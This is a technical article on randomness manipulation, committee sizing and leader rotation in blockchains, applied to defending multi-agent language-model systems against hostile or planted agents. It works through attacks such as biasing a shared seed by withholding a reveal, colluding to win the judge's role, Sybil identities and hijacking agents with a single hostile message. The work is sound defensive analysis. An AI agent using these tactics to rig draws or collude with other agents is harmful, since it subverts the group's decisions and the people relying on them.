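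Alpturer and Weinberg (2024), in *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum*, calculated the most an attacker could gain if everyone else were honest. Their attacker weighs each lost reward against the slots it would win, including the chance that those slots will let it manipulate the next seed too. Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg (2026), in *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV*, extended the method to uneven rewards. In one of their examples, five or more blocks in a row earn a bonus worth ten blocks, as might happen if the attacker needs several consecutive blocks to distort a market price. The two right-hand columns below, calculated from their results, show how much more the attacker earns than it would by behaving honestly.

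| Share of stake | Largest share of slots | Extra income, equal rewards | Extra income, bonus for five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.05% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 10.19% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 20.68% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 35% | 36.97% | 5.6% | 14–15% |

The gains are small because an attacker with 20% of the stake holds the last slot in only one epoch in five, and both of the last two slots in only one in 25. It also loses a reward each time it skips a block. The figures for the gains are calculated maximums, not measurements of actual manipulation, and Alpturer and colleagues chose the size of the bonus for illustration.

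An attacker who wants one particular slot can do better than these averages. If it ignores the cost of skipping blocks, an attacker with 20% of the stake can get a chosen slot in the next epoch about 24% of the time. This figure accounts for every number of final slots the attacker might hold, but not for preparation in earlier epochs. Tapolcai, Ladóczki and Nagy (2025), in *Slot a la carte*, warn that several stakers might join forces temporarily when they foresee a lucrative slot. Their *RANDAO target slot attack analysis* simulates attacks that work towards a chosen slot over successive epochs, and reports that an attacker above a certain size could secure almost any future slot.

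Algorand's original seed rule has a milder version of the same problem. An attacker with several accounts may hold more than one of the best tickets in a round, and can publish whichever one gives them a better seed for the next round. Ferreira, Hahn and Weinberg (2022), in *Optimal Strategic Mining Against Cryptographic Self-Selection in Proof-of-Stake*, proved that this is profitable however small the attacker's stake. But *Computing Optimal Manipulations in Cryptographic Self-Selection Proof-of-Stake Protocols* (2024) finds that an attacker with 10% of the stake can lead at most 10.08% of the rounds, and notes that Algorand appears to have since changed the rule. According to *Profitable Manipulations of Cryptographic Self-Selection are Statistically Detectable* (2024), an attacker can't profit this way without leaving statistical traces.

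In a group of language-model agents, the last revealer's advantage could matter more, because a hostile agent may want only one role and usually loses nothing by staying silent. The group can penalize silence by excluding any agent that fails to reveal from that draw. A lone hostile agent then gains nothing by withholding, but if two of six agents are hostile, one can withhold to help the other. If both reveal honestly, one of them gets the judge's role a third of the time. If one of them reveals last and stays silent whenever neither would get the role, the other has a one-in-five chance in the replacement draw, which raises their combined chance to 47%. If both reveal last, their combined chance is 57%.

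Alpturer and colleagues examine two remedies for Ethereum. Longer epochs reduced the gain from manipulation under all four reward schemes they tried. Penalties for missing slots near the end of an epoch can make honest behavior the best strategy, to within a small margin. In their example, the penalty applies only to the last eight slots, is largest for the final one, and increases if a validator misses several. Honest validators that go offline near the end of an epoch would presumably pay it too.

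A group can also remove the option of withholding by using a suitable threshold signature. Any $K$ of the $n$ members can combine their shares into a signature, which is the same whichever $K$ members take part, and the group uses its hash as the seed. If six agents require four shares, two hostile agents can't compute the seed early, and they can't block it because the four honest agents are enough. *Unpredictable RANDAO*, a proposal for Ethereum, uses committee signatures of this kind to reduce the attacker's options from $2^k$ to $k+1$. *Distributed Randomness Using Weighted VUFs* (2025) describes joint randomness for the blockchain Aptos that added only 133 milliseconds of delay in a test with 112 validators. A less drastic change, proposed in *Commit-Reveal²* (2025), is to randomize the order of the reveals so that an attacker can't easily arrange to be last.

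### Keeping the winner secret until it acts

Ethereum announces the result of its draw at least one epoch (about six minutes) in advance, so everyone knows which validators are coming up. Heimbach, Vonlanthen and colleagues (2024), in *Deanonymizing Ethereum Validators*, explain how an attacker could exploit this. If a validator fails to deliver its block, the next one can collect the transaction fees and trading profits it left behind. The next validator therefore has a motive to cut its predecessor off from the network during the four seconds allowed for submitting a block. To do this it needs the victim's IP address, which the blockchain doesn't list.

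Heimbach and colleagues showed that these addresses are easy to find. Each validator votes once per epoch, and Ethereum spreads the votes over 64 channels. A machine normally forwards other validators' votes in only two of the channels. If it repeatedly sends one validator's votes in the other channels too, that validator probably runs on it. The researchers located more than 15% of all validators in three days with four listening nodes. The Ethereum Foundation paid them a reward for reporting the problem.

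*Single secret leader election* (Boneh, Eskandarian and colleagues, 2020) defines a lottery that picks exactly one winner, and only the winner finds out. The winner can later reveal itself and prove that it won. The election works even if many registered members never send a message. Algorand's sortition also hides the winners, but it can produce several of them or none.

One way to run such an election is to have each member put a disguised token into a shared list. Members then take turns shuffling the list and changing the disguises, so that nobody can follow a token from one shuffle to the next. Finally, a public random number is used to choose a position in the list. Only the owner of the token there can recognize it and prove ownership. One scheme by Boneh and colleagues needs very little computation but is slightly less secure.

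A secret election is still vulnerable to a biased seed. In the token scheme, an attacker can recognize its own tokens, so it benefits if it can choose between several random numbers. A secret election also doesn't stop a planted agent from winning, and it hides that agent from the rest of the group.

### Attackers who can act after the first message

Algorand relies on the attacker being unable to call back a message the leader has sent. In *Secret Quorums*, Perion, Tucci-Piergiovanni and Bazzi consider an attacker that may be able to. This attacker can instantly take over any members it chooses, up to a fixed number, and it controls the order in which messages arrive. When a committee member votes, the attacker lets an already compromised member see the vote first and learns the sender's identity from the proof. Before enough honest members have received the vote, the attacker takes over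 the sender and stops it from supporting the decision. If the committee is small, the attacker can repeat this until too few votes are left.

Most attackers on the open internet can't delay messages and read them before passing them on, but in a group of agents, whoever controls the hub or the message router can. That attacker then only has to compromise the sender quickly enough, perhaps with a single hostile message.

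Small groups can avoid the problem by letting everyone vote. The survey *Byzantine Agreement with Less Communication* (Cohen, Keidar and Naor, 2021) describes a proof that protection against an attacker who can remove messages after seeing them requires communication that grows with the square of the number of members. For six members the square is 36, which is manageable. For a group the size of the 1,200 agents involved in the Hugging Face attack, it is 1.44 million.

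Perion and colleagues keep the small committee but hide its members even after they vote. They use a ring VRF, which combines a VRF with a ring signature. It proves that one of a listed set of members won the draw and signed the vote, but doesn't reveal which one. An attacker who sees the finished decision still can't tell whom to compromise. If the attacker can control up to $f$ of the $n$ members, the chance of correctly guessing that a given honest member is on a committee of $k$ is at most $k/(n-f)$. For a committee of 10 drawn from 100 members, with $f=20$, that is 12.5%.

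The proposal assumes that the attacker can't read messages between honest members but may see who messages whom and how long each message is. To keep these patterns from identifying the committee, the members have to bundle many decisions together and relay the bundles through one another. Six agents working on one question don't have many decisions to bundle, and Heimbach and colleagues' results show how much an attacker can learn from traffic when a network doesn't take such precautions. If the judge explains its verdict, its writing style may also identify it, especially if the agents run on different models, because ring signatures don't hide style.

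### One participant with many names

If a lottery gives every identity an equal chance, an attacker can win more often by registering more identities. An attacker who adds six fake agents to a group of six honest ones wins half of the draws, and one who adds 24 wins 80%. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Groups of software agents are especially vulnerable because copying an agent takes almost no effort.

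Algorand gives every unit of currency an equal chance instead. A member with $w$ units out of $W$ has $w$ tickets, each of which wins with probability $\tau/W$. Korkmaz and colleagues explain that splitting the money among several accounts doesn't help, because the number of winning tickets follows a binomial distribution that depends only on how many tickets there are. Ten accounts with 10 units each therefore have the same chances between them as one account with 100 units.

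Fake identities are now useless, but influence depends on wealth, so Algorand has to assume that honest members own more than two thirds of the money. Members also no longer have equal chances in the draw. An account that holds 30% of the money wins 30% of the draws for a single leader, so a static outside attacker will target the largest account.

The alternative is to control who can join. Chen and Micali note that with closed membership, Algorand only needs two thirds of its users to be honest, regardless of how much money they have. Somebody then has to decide which agents to admit and prevent any participant from joining under several names, which gives attackers another central target.

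Genuine identities can also fail together. Heimbach and colleagues found one machine that hosted more than 19,000 of Ethereum's roughly one million validators, so an attacker who broke into it would get almost 2% of the slots at once. Agents that share a computer, a model or a set of instructions have the same weakness. An attacker who can hijack all six agents with one message controls whichever one the lottery picks.

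### What a company can leave out

A company that runs all its own agents already controls who joins, so it doesn't need stake or any other defense against fake identities. It can use the simple drawing program with the random number generator built into its operating system. If the company wants to keep the judge's identity secret, the program can send the name privately to the chosen agent and the software that accepts the verdict. The other agents don't need to verify the draw if they already take instructions from the same company.

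The requirements grow when the participants don't trust a common operator.

| | One company's agents | Agents of several known companies | Open network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers from outside the language models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against fake identities | Existing access controls | Agreed limit on agents per company | Stake or another scarce resource |
| Jointly produced seed | Only if insiders may tamper with the draw | Yes | Yes |
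| Private draw with proof | Rarely | If attackers can strike during a term | If attackers can strike during a term |
| Anonymous votes | No | Only against very fast attackers | Only against very fast attackers |

The main risk for a single company is that someone gains access to the drawing program or its seed. The company can keep the seed away from the agents, log every draw, and require a second person to approve code changes. If that isn't enough, it can split the key for a threshold signature among three machines run by different teams, so that any two can produce the seed but one alone cannot. An intruder on one machine could then neither predict the next judge nor stop the draw. The software that assigns roles would still need protection, because an intruder there could ignore the result.

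## Random committees and how large they must be

A fair draw can still produce a bad committee. Suppose a group of $n$ agents, $b$ of them hostile, draws $k$ members to vote on everyone's behalf. Chance alone will sometimes give the hostile agents more than half of the seats. The number of seats they get follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing from a pool without putting anything back, so the chance of a hostile majority is

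$$P=\sum_{i>k/2}\frac{\binom{b}{i}\binom{n-b}{k-i}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The denominator is the number of possible committees. Each numerator is the number of committees with exactly $i$ hostile members, which equals the number of ways to choose those $i$ members times the number of ways to fill the other seats with honest agents.

### A committee of three from nine agents

Nine agents, two of them hostile, can form 84 different committees of three. Seven of these contain both hostile agents, one for each honest agent that could take the third seat. A randomly chosen committee therefore has a 7/84, or 8.3%, chance of a hostile majority. If all nine agents voted, the two hostile ones could not outvote the other seven.

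If the group draws a new committee for every decision, the 8.3% risk recurs with each draw. After eight independent draws, at least one hostile majority is slightly more likely than not. After 50 draws, the probability of at least one is $1-(77/84)^{50}$, or about 99%, and the average number of hostile majorities is about four.

A committee of five removes the risk, because two agents can't fill three seats. In general, $b$ hostile agents can't hold a majority on a committee of $2b+1$ or more. This is useful for a small team that is confident about the maximum number of hostile members, but the guarantee is lost if that number is too low. The next table shows the chance that an outside attacker controls the vote if it compromises agents before the draw.

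| Agents compromised | Permanent committee of 3, known to the attacker | Random committee of 3 | Random committee of 5 | All nine vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 8.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 40% | 36% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 60% | 64% | 100% |

If most agents are honest, a random committee is much safer than a permanent one but less safe than asking every agent. The figures for random committees also apply to planted agents, but not to an attacker who can wait for the draw and compromise the members before they vote, unless the committee stays secret, as in Algorand.

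Honest agents also make mistakes, and a small committee can tolerate fewer mistakes than a large one. Suppose each honest agent answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, and hostile agents always vote for the wrong answer.

| Who votes | Correct decisions, no hostile agents | Correct decisions, two hostile agents among nine |
|---|---|---|
| One random agent | 90% | 70% |
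| Random committee of 3 | 97% | 81% |
| Random committee of 5 | 99% | 89% |
| All nine | 99.9% | 97% |

Cutting the vote from nine agents to three costs about three percentage points when everyone is honest and 16 when two agents are hostile. A team that tests its committee only under normal conditions would therefore underestimate what it gives up. (Agents that share a model tend to make the same mistakes, so extra votes help less than the table suggests.)

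### Drawing from a large pool

When the pool is much larger than the committee, removing one agent barely changes the mix of those that remain. Each seat is then hostile with probability $p=b/n$, more or less independently of the others, and the binomial distribution gives a good approximation:

$$P\approx\sum_{i>k/2}\binom{k}{i}p^i(1-p)^{k-i}.$$

This formula overstates the danger in small pools. For the committee of three from nine agents, it gives 12.6%, while the exact chance is 8.3%. For a committee of 11 with 20% of the pool hostile, the exact chance is 0.08% in a pool of 30, 0.4% in a pool of 50 and 0.75% in a pool of 100, while the formula gives 1.2% for all three.

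| Committee size | Hostile majority, 20% of pool hostile | At least once in 50 draws, 20% hostile | Hostile majority, one third of pool hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 99.6% | 26% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 95% | 21% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 82% | 17% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 44% | 12% |
| 21 | 0.10% | 4.7% | 5.6% |
| 31 | 0.009% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| 51 | 0.00008% | 0.004% | 0.7% |

The hostile share matters more than the size of the pool. Adding two seats to a large committee cuts the risk by a little over a third when 20% of agents are hostile, but by only a little over a tenth when one third are. A committee of 21 that looks safe with 20% hostile agents would come under the attacker's control once in 18 draws if the share were one third.

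All the sizes in the table are odd because a committee with an even number of members can tie. With 20% hostile agents, a committee of four has a hostile majority only 2.7% of the time, but it splits two against two 15% of the time. Whether that is better than a committee of three depends on what the group does with a tie. If the group does nothing, the attacker can delay decisions more often than it can control them.

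### How Algorand and Ethereum chose their numbers

The same choice arises in blockchains, with far more members and decisions. Gilad, Hemo and colleagues (2017), in *Algorand: Scaling Byzantine Agreements for Cryptocurrencies*, built a working version of Algorand and assumed that hostile users held at most 20% of the money. An ordinary voting step had an expected committee size of 2,000, and a proposal needed more than 1,370 votes (68.5% of that size).

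They chose these numbers to satisfy two conditions. First, the honest members must be able to pass the threshold without any hostile votes, because otherwise the attacker could block every decision by staying silent. Second, the hostile members plus half of the honest ones must not be able to pass it. A hostile member can vote for two conflicting proposals at once, so both might otherwise pass if the honest members split evenly.

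On average, a committee of 2,000 has 1,600 honest and 400 hostile members. The threshold of 1,370 is below the number of honest members and above 1,200, the sum of the hostile members and half of the honest ones. The numbers vary from draw to draw because every unit of money has an independent chance of winning a seat. The number of honest members has a standard deviation of 40, so it would have to fall almost six standard deviations below its average to miss the threshold. Gilad and colleagues calculated that a committee violates either condition with a probability of five in a billion.

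The conditions also explain why a stronger assumed attacker requires a much larger committee. If $h$ is the honest share, the threshold, as a fraction of the committee, must lie between $1-h/2$ and $h$. That interval is 20 percentage points wide at $h=80\%$, five points wide at $h=70\%$, and disappears at two thirds. Random variation shrinks only with the square root of the committee's size, so an interval a quarter as wide requires a committee about 16 times as large. Lowering the honest share from 80% to 70% would therefore increase the committee from 2,000 members to roughly 32,000.

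Gilad and colleagues used a committee with an expected size of 10,000 and a threshold of 7,400 votes to declare a block final. This committee has to protect the result even if the attacker temporarily controls the whole network and decides which votes reach whom. They put the chance of two conflicting results at less than one in ten million per 1,000 rounds.

The Algorand blockchain now in operation uses different numbers. Its current specification has one committee with an expected size of 1,500 and a threshold of 1,112 to certify a block, and others of between 500 and 6,000 for the remaining votes. Benhamouda, Blum and colleagues explain in *Analyzing the Real-World Security of the Algorand Blockchain* that the designers made committees larger where a wrong decision would be worse than a delay. The certifying committee is one such case. If hostile users held 20% of the money and stayed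 silent, the honest members would miss the threshold about once in 200 attempts and the group would have to try again. To certify two conflicting blocks, the attacker would need a committee more than eight standard deviations from the average.

Precise committee sizes don't by themselves give a precise guarantee for the whole protocol. Benhamouda and colleagues proved that the overall design is sound, but some of their numerical guarantees are weak. They could not establish a meaningful minimum probability that the system keeps making decisions when the network is slow for an unknown period.

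Ethereum sets a minimum committee size of 128. Benjamin Edgington describes the calculation in *Part 2* (2026) of his online book about Ethereum's design, eth2book.info. It assumes that an attacker controls one third of all validators and needs two thirds of a committee. Ethereum's designers wanted the attacker's chance of getting that many seats to be at most $2^{-40}$, or about one in a trillion. They calculated a minimum of 111 members, although 109 would have been enough, and rounded up to the next power of two.

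A target of one in a trillion is reasonable given how many committees Ethereum could draw, which is about 168 million a year at the minimum size and the maximum number of committees. A failure chance of $2^{-40}$ for each would add up to about one in 6,500 per year. With 128 members, the chance per committee is actually about six in a quadrillion, so an attacker who can influence the seed would have to choose among about 160 seeds to raise it to one in a trillion. Edgington notes that the minimum size matters little in the current design, because all the committees in a slot vote on the same information and act as one much larger committee.

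### What the committee has to guarantee

A committee can be smaller if it needs only one honest member rather than an honest majority. *The Power of Random Choice* (Granström and Olsson, 2026) reports figures from an earlier analysis, Tail-Hammer, for a pool of a billion participants that is 30% hostile and a failure chance of $2^{-60}$. If messages arrive reliably, the expected committee size must be 376 to ensure that any accepted result has at least one honest supporter, and 2,180 to ensure that most of its supporters are honest. Shrinking the pool to 10,000 participants reduces these sizes relatively little, to 363 and 1,778.

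The weaker guarantee is attractive for language-model agents that check one another's work. If a reviewer can prove an objection by supplying a test that the code fails, one honest and competent reviewer can stop a bad change. When 20% of a large pool is hostile, a random committee of three is entirely hostile 0.8% of the time, and a committee of five 0.03% of the time. The group still needs a program to run the tests, or hostile reviewers could block good changes with false objections. If the objection is a matter of opinion, the group needs an honest majority.

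Granström and Olsson also propose smaller numbers than Tail-Hammer. For a failure chance of $2^{-128}$ and at least one honest supporter, they reduce the expected committee size from 828 to 249 and the votes needed from 481 to 74. They treat those 74 votes as a random sample of the committee. But a committee of 249 from a pool that is 30% hostile has about 75 hostile members, so anyone who can choose which votes arrive could often collect 74 hostile ones. Granström and Olsson therefore consider a separate minimum number of votes that a participant must receive before accepting a result, and find that it isn't always compatible with their smaller numbers.

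The same mistake is easy to make in a group of agents. A program might invite eleven agents to vote and, to save time, accept the first five answers. Those five are not a random sample, because a hostile agent can answer immediately without reading anything. If three of the eleven are hostile, they can take three of the first five places every time. The program should either draw five agents at random and wait for all of them, or count a missing answer as a vote against.

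### Why thousands of votes are too many for language models

An Algorand vote is a short message, and most of the computing work is checking signatures. In the tests by Gilad and colleagues, each user needed about 6.5% of one processor core, and agreement on a block took about 12 seconds. A language-model judge must read the discussion before voting. If the discussion is 5,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), a single decision requires three judges to read 15,000 tokens in total, or 2,000 judges to read ten million.

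A more basic difference is that honest Algorand users apply the same rules to the same block and normally reach the same result, while honest language models often disagree. With 20% hostile agents and a threshold of 68.5%, at least about 86% of the honest agents must choose the same answer, since $0.685/0.8\approx0.86$. If only 75% of them do, a committee of 2,000 would almost never reach the threshold. A larger committee would be even less likely to reach it, because the share of votes for that answer would stay closer to its average of $0.8\times0.75=60\%$.

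Most teams also don't have 2,000 separate agents to draw from. The blockchain calculations assume that an attacker has to pay for each additional hostile member, but calling one model 2,000 times produces 2,000 votes with the same weaknesses.

### A small committee that can call in the rest

A group can use fewer agents by starting with a small committee that has a strict threshold and asking more agents only when the committee disagrees. In *Strict voting threshold (e.g. 99%) instead of 2/3?*, a discussion among Ethereum researchers, one participant recalls an idea of approving a block with the votes of either 42 out of 50 members or 90 out of 135. The participant says an attacker with one third of the stake is equally unlikely to reach either threshold. The probabilities actually differ, at about two in ten trillion for the smaller committee and three in a quadrillion for the larger, but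 both are below Ethereum's limit of one in a trillion. The smaller committee is more fragile, because nine silent members are enough to stop it from approving a block.

According to Granström and Olsson, GearBox, a design for blockchains that split their work among many committees, uses this trade-off deliberately. Its small committees are large enough to prevent wrong decisions but may get stuck. A separate blockchain detects when this happens and draws a new committee with different settings.

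The nine agents, two of them hostile, could draw three members at random and accept their answer only if it is unanimous. Otherwise the other six vote as well, and the majority of all nine decides. If the honest agents always agree, the hostile ones can't win, because they can't fill all three seats. They can only force a full vote in the 58% of draws that include at least one of them. If they always do so, the average decision takes 6.5 votes instead of nine. It takes only three when nobody is hostile.

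With honest agents that are right 90% of the time, as before, this procedure makes the correct decision 96.5% of the time and uses 7.1 votes on average. The full vote uses nine votes and is right 97.4% of the time, while a simple majority of three is right 81% of the time. Without hostile agents, the procedure uses 4.6 votes on average. These figures are calculated on the assumption that agents make mistakes independently, and they don't cover an attacker who can compromise all three members after the draw.

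### A majority over many small subsets

An agent can consider many possible committees and follow the majority, instead of relying on one random committee. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) developed this method in *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, before language-model agents became common. It protects agents trained by reinforcement learning when some of the messages they read from peers may be hostile.

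During training, the agent learns to choose an action after reading only $k$ randomly selected messages. In use, it works out which action it would choose after reading each possible subset of $k$ messages, then takes the most common one. If the action is a number, such as a speed, it takes the median.

In a group of nine, each agent receives eight messages, which form 28 pairs ($k=2$). If two messages are hostile, 15 pairs are entirely honest and 13 include at least one hostile message. An agent that read a single random pair would see a hostile message 46% of the time. If it instead takes one vote from each pair, the hostile messages can influence at most 13 votes, so any action with 14 or more votes has at least one from an entirely honest pair.

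For $N$ agents and up to $C$ hostile messages, Sun and colleagues guarantee this whenever the winning action gets more than

$$\binom{N-1}{k}-\binom{N-1-C}{k}$$

votes. The agent can check the condition every time it acts, provided it has a reliable upper limit for $C$. The guarantee is that honest messages alone could have led to the chosen action, which doesn't make it the best action. It also requires the clean pairs to agree. If the 15 clean pairs split eight to seven and the other 13 all support a hostile action, the hostile action wins, but with too few votes for the guarantee to apply.

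For numerical actions, the condition is that more than half of the subsets are clean:

$$\binom{N-1-C}{k}>\frac12\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The result then lies within the range of values that clean subsets produce. With eight messages, the method tolerates three hostile messages if each subset has one message, two if it has two, and one if it has three. Larger subsets let the agent combine more information, but each is more likely to include a hostile message. In a large group with 20% hostile messages, the limit is three messages per subset, because the chance that such a subset is clean is $0.8^3$, just over one half.

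Sun and colleagues tested the method with nine agents collecting food in a simulated world and ten agents managing inventories. The method used pairs of messages, and the attackers had learned to reduce the victim's reward as much as possible. With one or two hostile messages, the protected agents did about as well as without an attack. With three, the guarantee no longer held, but the protected agents still did better than unprotected agents and agents trained against attacks. Under strong attacks, those two groups sometimes did worse than an agent that ignored its peers.

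These agents used small neural networks, so 28 calculations per action required little computing power. If nine language-model agents used the method in every round, they would need 252 model calls instead of nine. Sun and colleagues also offer a version that reduces computation by reading only a random selection of the subsets. Its guarantee holds with high probability if the selection is large enough. The saving is limited when clean subsets have only a narrow majority. If an agent reads nine of the 28 pairs, clean pairs are in the majority only 60% of the time. In the experiments, even a single random pair worked much better under attack than no defense, because real attackers rarely achieve the worst case.

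Both versions treat all messages as equally trustworthy. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, instead give more weight to messages from language-model agents whose measured confidence is higher. They report strong results even when six out of seven agents (85.7%) are faulty. No equal-weight vote could withstand six colluding agents in a group of seven, so this result depends on the confidence measure separating honest agents from faulty ones.

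## Rotating the leader

A committee can vote only on what has been proposed, and in many agreement protocols the leader makes the proposals. If the leader changes often and the other members can reject a bad proposal, a hostile leader can do little more than waste its own turn. How much those wasted turns delay the group depends on how it picks the next leader and how long a turn takes.

### One round with seven agents

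Yin, Malkhi and colleagues (2018), in *HotStuff*, describe a leader-based protocol that the blockchains Libra and Flow later adopted in some form. It tolerates up to $f$ hostile members in a group of $3f+1$, so a group of seven can include two. A round works like this:

1. The leader sends a proposal to all the members.
2. Each member checks the proposal and, if it agrees, sends the leader a signed vote.
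3. Once the leader has five votes, it combines them into a certificate and sends that to everyone, as proof that enough members agreed.
4. The group votes again on the same proposal in two further phases, so that a later leader can't undo a decision on which some members have already acted.
5. The next leader takes over. If the round doesn't produce a decision before a timeout, the members move on to the next leader anyway.

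The number of votes needed, called the quorum, is $n-f$, or five out of seven, so that two conflicting proposals can't both pass. Any two sets of five members have at least three members in common, and at most two of those are hostile, so at least one honest member would have to vote for both proposals, which honest members don't do. A hostile leader also can't pass a proposal that the honest members reject, since there are only two hostile votes. It can still stay silent until the timeout, or choose whichever acceptable proposal suits it best.

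*Reaching Consensus in the Byzantine Empire* (2022) contrasts HotStuff with older protocols such as PBFT, which keep the same leader as long as it works. HotStuff changes leaders after every decision so that hostile members can't dominate the record. Frequent changes are practical because members send their votes only to the leader. One vote among seven agents takes 12 messages this way, compared with 42 if every agent writes to every other. Language-model agents gain less from sending fewer messages, because their delays come mostly from the models writing and reading answers.

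### Two systems built for language models

BlockAgents, a system from 2024, divides its agents into workers, who answer the question, and evaluators, who judge the answers. According to *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025), the first evaluator to produce a valid block, which contains its assessments and the workers' rewards, becomes the leader. The evaluators then debate the block, and if it doesn't win a majority of their votes within a set number of rounds, the process restarts with a new leader.

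Making the first agent to produce a block the leader is a poor substitute for choosing the leader at random. If producing a block takes a random amount of time, as in Bitcoin mining, an evaluator twice as fast as each of the other six will lead 25% of the time, and one ten times as fast will lead 63% of the time. If the work takes a fixed amount of time, the fastest evaluator always leads. A planted agent can win by skipping the assessment and submitting invented scores, provided the block still counts as valid. An outside attacker can work out which agent to target by watching who usually wins.

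*A Weighted Byzantine Fault Tolerance Consensus Driven Trusted Multiple Large Language Models Network* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes Trusted MultiLLMN, which uses a two-phase voting method based on the quality of the answers. In the first phase, the leader sends its answer to the other models. Each writes its own answer and compares the two. It votes against the leader if its own answer is better and for the leader otherwise, and sends its answer along with the vote. The leader needs more than two thirds of the total voting weight, including its own. In the second phase, the leader sends out a certificate of the vote and needs confirmations from more than two thirds of the weight.

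Jo classes Luo and colleagues' design as a rotating-leader system, in which a new leader takes over if a round fails. But Luo and colleagues describe the leader as whichever model receives the user's request. Leadership therefore moves with the requests, and an attacker who can influence where they go can choose the leader. If a vote fails because of network delays, the same leader tries again after a longer wait. If the other models catch the leader misbehaving, the system advises the user to ask a model on another device.

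The weight of each vote is a mix of the model's answer quality and its trustworthiness:

$$W_{i,j}=\alpha A_{i,j}+\beta B_{i,j},\qquad \alpha+\beta=1.$$

Here $A_{i,j}$ and $B_{i,j}$ are the quality and trust weights that leader $i$ gives to model $j$, and each set adds up to 1. The leader recalculates them from the previous round, so a hostile leader could assign most of the weight to itself and other hostile models. The safety proof assumes that hostile models hold less than a third of the weight, so the other models would need some way to check the weights the leader assigns.

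Weighted voting also makes some models more valuable targets. Luo and colleagues had 15 volunteers rate ten language models and calculated quality weights from 0.027 to 0.206. The two highest-rated models, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o, together held 38% of the weight. If quality alone determined the weights, an attacker could block every decision by compromising those two models, instead of the four needed with equal votes.

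In simulations, the weighted method reached agreement more often than three other protocols. Luo and colleagues call this consensus security, but it measures how often a proposal gets enough votes, not whether the answer is right. They also drew the models' trust weights from a probability distribution instead of measuring how the models behaved.

### How many rounds hostile leaders waste

Suppose two of the seven agents are hostile, every hostile leader wastes its round, and every honest leader succeeds. The group can follow a fixed order, draw a new leader independently each round, or shuffle the agents at the start of each task and work through the list until a leader succeeds. If it shuffles, it keeps the order hidden and reveals one name at a time.

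| | Fixed order | Independent draws | New shuffle for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rounds wasted per task | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| First two leaders both hostile | 4.8% | 8.2% | 4.8% |
| First three leaders all hostile | 0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Most rounds wasted in a row | 2 | No limit | 2 |
| Chance of guessing the first leader | 100% | 14% | 14% |

With $b$ hostile agents among $n$, drawing each leader independently wastes $b/(n-b)$ rounds on average, and shuffling wastes $b/(n-b+1)$. The difference is small, but independent draws can pick the same hostile agent repeatedly. If a task has a 2.3% chance of three hostile leaders in a row, the chance of this happening at least once in 50 tasks is 69%.

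Luo and colleagues give a matching formula for the chance of reaching agreement within $k$ attempts:

$$1-\left(\frac{f}{3f+1}\right)^k.$$

With $f=2$ and $k=3$, the formula gives 97.7%. This is right if each attempt has a newly drawn leader. However, the formula accompanies a retry procedure in which the same leader proposes again, so if the first attempt has a hostile leader, all three do.

The fixed-order figures assume that the agents are in random order and that each task starts at a random point in it. But if two planted agents are next to each other in the order and the attacker can time its requests, it can submit every important task just as their turns come up and waste two rounds each time.

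A shuffle is more predictable if the group uses one list for several tasks. Suppose all seven agents have to lead once before any of them leads again. An attacker who keeps track of past leaders has a 14% chance of guessing the first leader, 33% for the fifth, 50% for the sixth and 100% for the last. An attacker who picks a new target before every round is right 37% of the time on average. Two hostile agents can also get four turns in a row if they take the last two places on one list and the first two on the next, which happens at one reshuffle in 441.

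Shuffling again for each task avoids most of this. The list then matters only when a leader fails, and with two hostile agents the group never needs more than three leaders. By the third, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly has risen only to 20%. A program that draws leaders can do this without storing a list, by picking each new leader from the agents that haven't yet led the current task.

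### Choosing leaders by their record

A group that remembers which leaders failed can waste fewer rounds, but its leaders become easier to guess. The next table shows what happens if the group gives agents lottery tickets according to their past performance. Again, two of the seven agents are hostile.

| Tickets | Average rounds wasted | Attacker's best chance of guessing the leader |
|---|---|---|
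| Same number for everyone | 0.40 | 14% |
| 3 for each honest agent, 1 for each hostile one | 0.13 | 18% |
| 12 for the best agent, 3 for each other honest one, 1 for each hostile one | 0.08 | 46% |
| All tickets for the best agent | 0 | 100% |

Giving the worst agents fewer tickets removes two thirds of the waste and barely helps an outside attacker. Favoring the best agent as well removes very little more waste and makes that agent a clear target. A group could therefore use its records mainly to exclude leaders that have failed recently, and give the rest equal chances in the draw.

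Giving agents with better records more tickets in the lottery for leader works only if hostile agents have worse records. A planted agent that leads well until an important task comes up gets as many tickets as an honest agent, and it may lead permanently if the job always goes to the best performer. A record based on votes can also be unfair to honest leaders. If five of seven votes are needed and two hostile agents always vote no, an honest leader fails whenever one honest colleague disagrees with it.

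Trusted MultiLLMN chooses voters in a similar way. It groups the models into clusters, and one core model from each cluster votes. It favors models with high trust scores and fast connections, and repeats the selection as conditions change. In the simulations, five of ten models voted, and agreement was less frequent without this selection. An outside attacker who can estimate the trust scores and connection speeds can also estimate which models will vote.

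### Two objections to voting on a leader's answer

Jo makes two objections to leader-based systems for language models. The first is that several hostile leaders in a row cause long delays, because every failed round requires more slow model calls. The second is that a quorum can accept a mediocre answer from the leader when better ones are available. In Jo's example, seven agents produce answers of different quality, and the leader's is the fourth best. The three agents with worse answers vote for the leader's answer, which gives it a majority of four.

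The first objection is strongest when an attacker can predict or choose the leaders. If two of seven agents are hostile and each agent is equally likely to be drawn as leader, the average loss per task is 0.4 rounds, or 24 seconds if a round takes a minute. Even if a third of a large group is hostile, independent draws waste only half a round on average. Independent draws can still occasionally cause long delays, but a new shuffle for each task limits the delay to two rounds in the group of seven.

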